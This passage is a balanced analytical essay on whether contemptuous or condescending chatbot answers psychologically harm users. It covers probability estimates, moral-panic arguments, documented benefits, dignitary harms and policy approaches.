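Take it for granted that the training text carries contempt, which leaves four links. Suppose each of them has a 50% chance of holding if the ones before it hold. The chance that the whole chain holds is then

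0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, or about 6%

Suppose that if the chain holds, the model's contempt psychologically harms one user in 10,000. Among a billion users, that would be 100,000 people.

The multiplication is correct, but the result depends heavily on the inputs. If each link has an 80% chance, the total is 41%, and if each has a 30% chance, it is under 1%. The total also depends on how many links the chain is divided into. Splitting a 50% link into two links of 50% each halves the total, even though no new evidence has been added. The chain also isn't the only route to harm. If the model learned to condescend from post-training rather than from the web, the second link would fail, but the user would read the same answer.

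The figure of 100,000 is no better supported. One could make almost any product look dangerous by assuming a tiny rate of harm and multiplying it by a billion. Trials could hardly test that assumed rate. If 1% of users became severely distressed anyway, and contempt raised this to 1.01%, researchers would need about 16 million people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Records of a very large number of real conversations might reveal such cases, but they would rarely show what caused them.

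Two people can accept both figures and still disagree about what to do. Multiplying 6.25% by 100,000 gives an expected 6,250 people harmed. Suppose a safety filter would prevent all of this harm but make chatbots less helpful to people in distress, doing comparable harm to one in 100,000 of a billion users, or 10,000 people. Someone who only compares expected numbers would reject the filter. If it harmed one user in a million, or 1,000 people, the same person would accept it. Most of the disagreement could therefore be about how much harm the remedy would do.

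Others would not compare expected numbers. One person may refuse to restrict a useful product over a danger that is 94% likely not to exist, while another may find a 6% chance of 100,000 victims intolerable when the company that profits from the product could have run the tests. They disagree about who should bear the burden of proof, and better estimates of the four links would not settle that unless the estimates came close to 0 or 100%.

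Policy advice has differed in the same way. *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (Grady and Castro, 2023) advised policymakers to pause any new laws aimed at generative AI until exaggerated fears had died down. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) recommends legislating now against extreme harms, requiring companies to disclose more so that the evidence improves, and reviewing the laws' effects afterwards. It would regulate design features rather than content, so such laws might be harder to use against a chatbot's attitudes.

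### Users who can leave

Another objection is that adults choose what they read. Someone who finds a chatbot condescending can close it or try another, just as they can put down an unpleasant book.

But people have no reason to leave if they don't notice the slant, and switching doesn't help if other models share it. Some of the people affected are not users. A job applicant cannot leave a chatbot that an employer uses to judge her dialect, and the woman with schizophrenia cannot close the chat if her flatmates are the ones asking about her.

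Users' choice to use a chatbot also has more to do with who is responsible for harm than with whether harm occurs. People choose to smoke, and smoking still makes them ill. A sceptic could argue that users who stay with a condescending chatbot have accepted the risk, but that would not show that the risk is speculative.

### Earlier media scares

Critics of the alarm over chatbots often call it a moral panic, a burst of public fear out of proportion to the threat. They argue that new media repeatedly provoke fears of psychological damage, and that poor early studies seem to confirm these fears but better studies later find little harm. They say the fear of chatbots is still at an early stage of this pattern, and they expect it to fade as well.

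Freethink's *A tragedy, a lawsuit, and the birth of an AI moral panic* makes this argument about Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2024 and whose mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot. The article lists earlier lawsuits that blamed suicides on rock songs, a video game and a Netflix series. These generally failed, partly because the families could not show that the song or show had caused the death. The article interprets the published messages as showing that the chatbot tried to discourage the boy from suicide. It asks researchers to decide in advance what findings would show that AI is a problem, and to look for nontrivial effects using decent sample sizes and clinically validated measures.

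Before ChatGPT existed, Christopher Ferguson, the psychologist who disputed the research on violent media, raised a related objection to Facebook's internal studies. Facebook had asked young people whether Instagram affected their mental health. Ferguson argued that people often misjudge the causes of their own behaviour, especially when they are asked about something they can blame. The same doubt applies to people who say that a chatbot harmed them.

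The past cases are a good reason to distrust small early studies and dramatic anecdotes. They are a weaker reason to expect this fear to prove unfounded, because a list of fears that faded leaves out the warnings that were right, such as those about cigarettes. Social media is also a doubtful example of a fear that faded, since the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued as recently as 2024 that it is the main cause of a rise in mental health problems among teenagers.

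Calling a fear a moral panic also assumes that it is out of proportion to the threat, since that is part of the definition. Nobody can judge this without first knowing roughly how large the threat is. Even the Freethink article accepts that chatbots may cause real problems for some young people.

Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic*, tested whether a panic over ChatGPT was under way. They analysed 2,056 Dutch news articles about ChatGPT from January to October 2023 and surveyed the public repeatedly over the same period. A developing panic should have brought more attention and more negative views. People soon heard of ChatGPT, but the researchers found no clear sign of a panic in the news or among the public, and reading the news did not ultimately change people's views of ChatGPT's impact on society. This is evidence against the idea that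 every new technology sets off a panic, but the study covers one country and ends before the lawsuits over suicides and delusions.

### Benefits on the other side

Chatbots also help people. In CTV News' *He was lonely after his marriage ended* (2026), a man named Kitchen says he would probably have taken his own life if he had not found a chatbot when he did. His account may well be true, but, as with accounts of harm, nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on companion chatbots, describes reports of support and reduced loneliness, but also findings of greater reliance and loneliness among some heavy users. The effects seemed to depend heavily on how people used the chatbot and how vulnerable they were.

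According to this objection, if the benefits outweigh the harms, warnings could hurt people by driving them away from something that helps them. Techdirt's *Human Problems* adds that blaming technology for suicide can obscure suicide's social causes and undermine measures that work.

No one can yet calculate the net psychological effect of chatbots on their users. Diel and colleagues point out that trials showing benefits typically use chatbots built for mental health or have clinicians supervising, while reports of severe harm mostly come from people using general-purpose chatbots on their own. Because the two kinds of research cover different products in different circumstances, the benefits found in the trials can't be used to offset the reported harms.

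The benefits are also a better argument against banning chatbots than against improving them. If a developer removes the condescension from the flatmate answer and keeps the practical advice, the user loses nothing she wanted. It is hard to do this without also making the chatbot refuse to discuss mental illness, and people like Kitchen could lose a great deal if it did.

### Being demeaned without being distressed

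Wang and colleagues use the term "dignitary harms" for cases where people feel disrespected or demeaned, and observe that others often treat these harms as less important than changes in belief or behaviour. Dignitary harms in this sense still depend on people feeling bad. One can also object to a model's contempt without appealing to its psychological effects, on the grounds that demeaning people wrongs them even if they feel nothing.

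Suppose the woman with schizophrenia reads that she should reassure her flatmates and dismisses the advice, her mood and beliefs unchanged. The answer has still presented her as a danger because of her diagnosis. If her landlord had sent her the same sentence in a form letter, she could object to it without having to prove that it made her ill.

One reply is that nobody has wronged a user with schizophrenia, because a language model, unlike a landlord who holds her in contempt, may have no view of her. However, a company chose to offer the model to the public. If the company knows from audits that its model treats people with schizophrenia as dangerous, and it does nothing, she has a complaint against the company.

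A harder question is who decides what is demeaning. Ferguson, writing about a comedy special, distinguished between finding something offensive, which is subjective, and claiming that it does harm. He thought offended people have every right to criticise, but that letting them decide what others may see amounts to censorship. For Goldberg, too, who decides what counts as a slight is a huge political issue. The autistic adults Wohn and colleagues interviewed disagreed about the same piece of advice, so a developer who removed everything anyone found demeaning would also remove answers that others valued.

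Comparing a model's answers to people with and without a diagnosis would make the judgement less subjective, though some differences are welcome. A developer who found an insulting difference could correct it without waiting for a six-month trial, but would have no grounds to claim that the correction had protected anyone's mental health.
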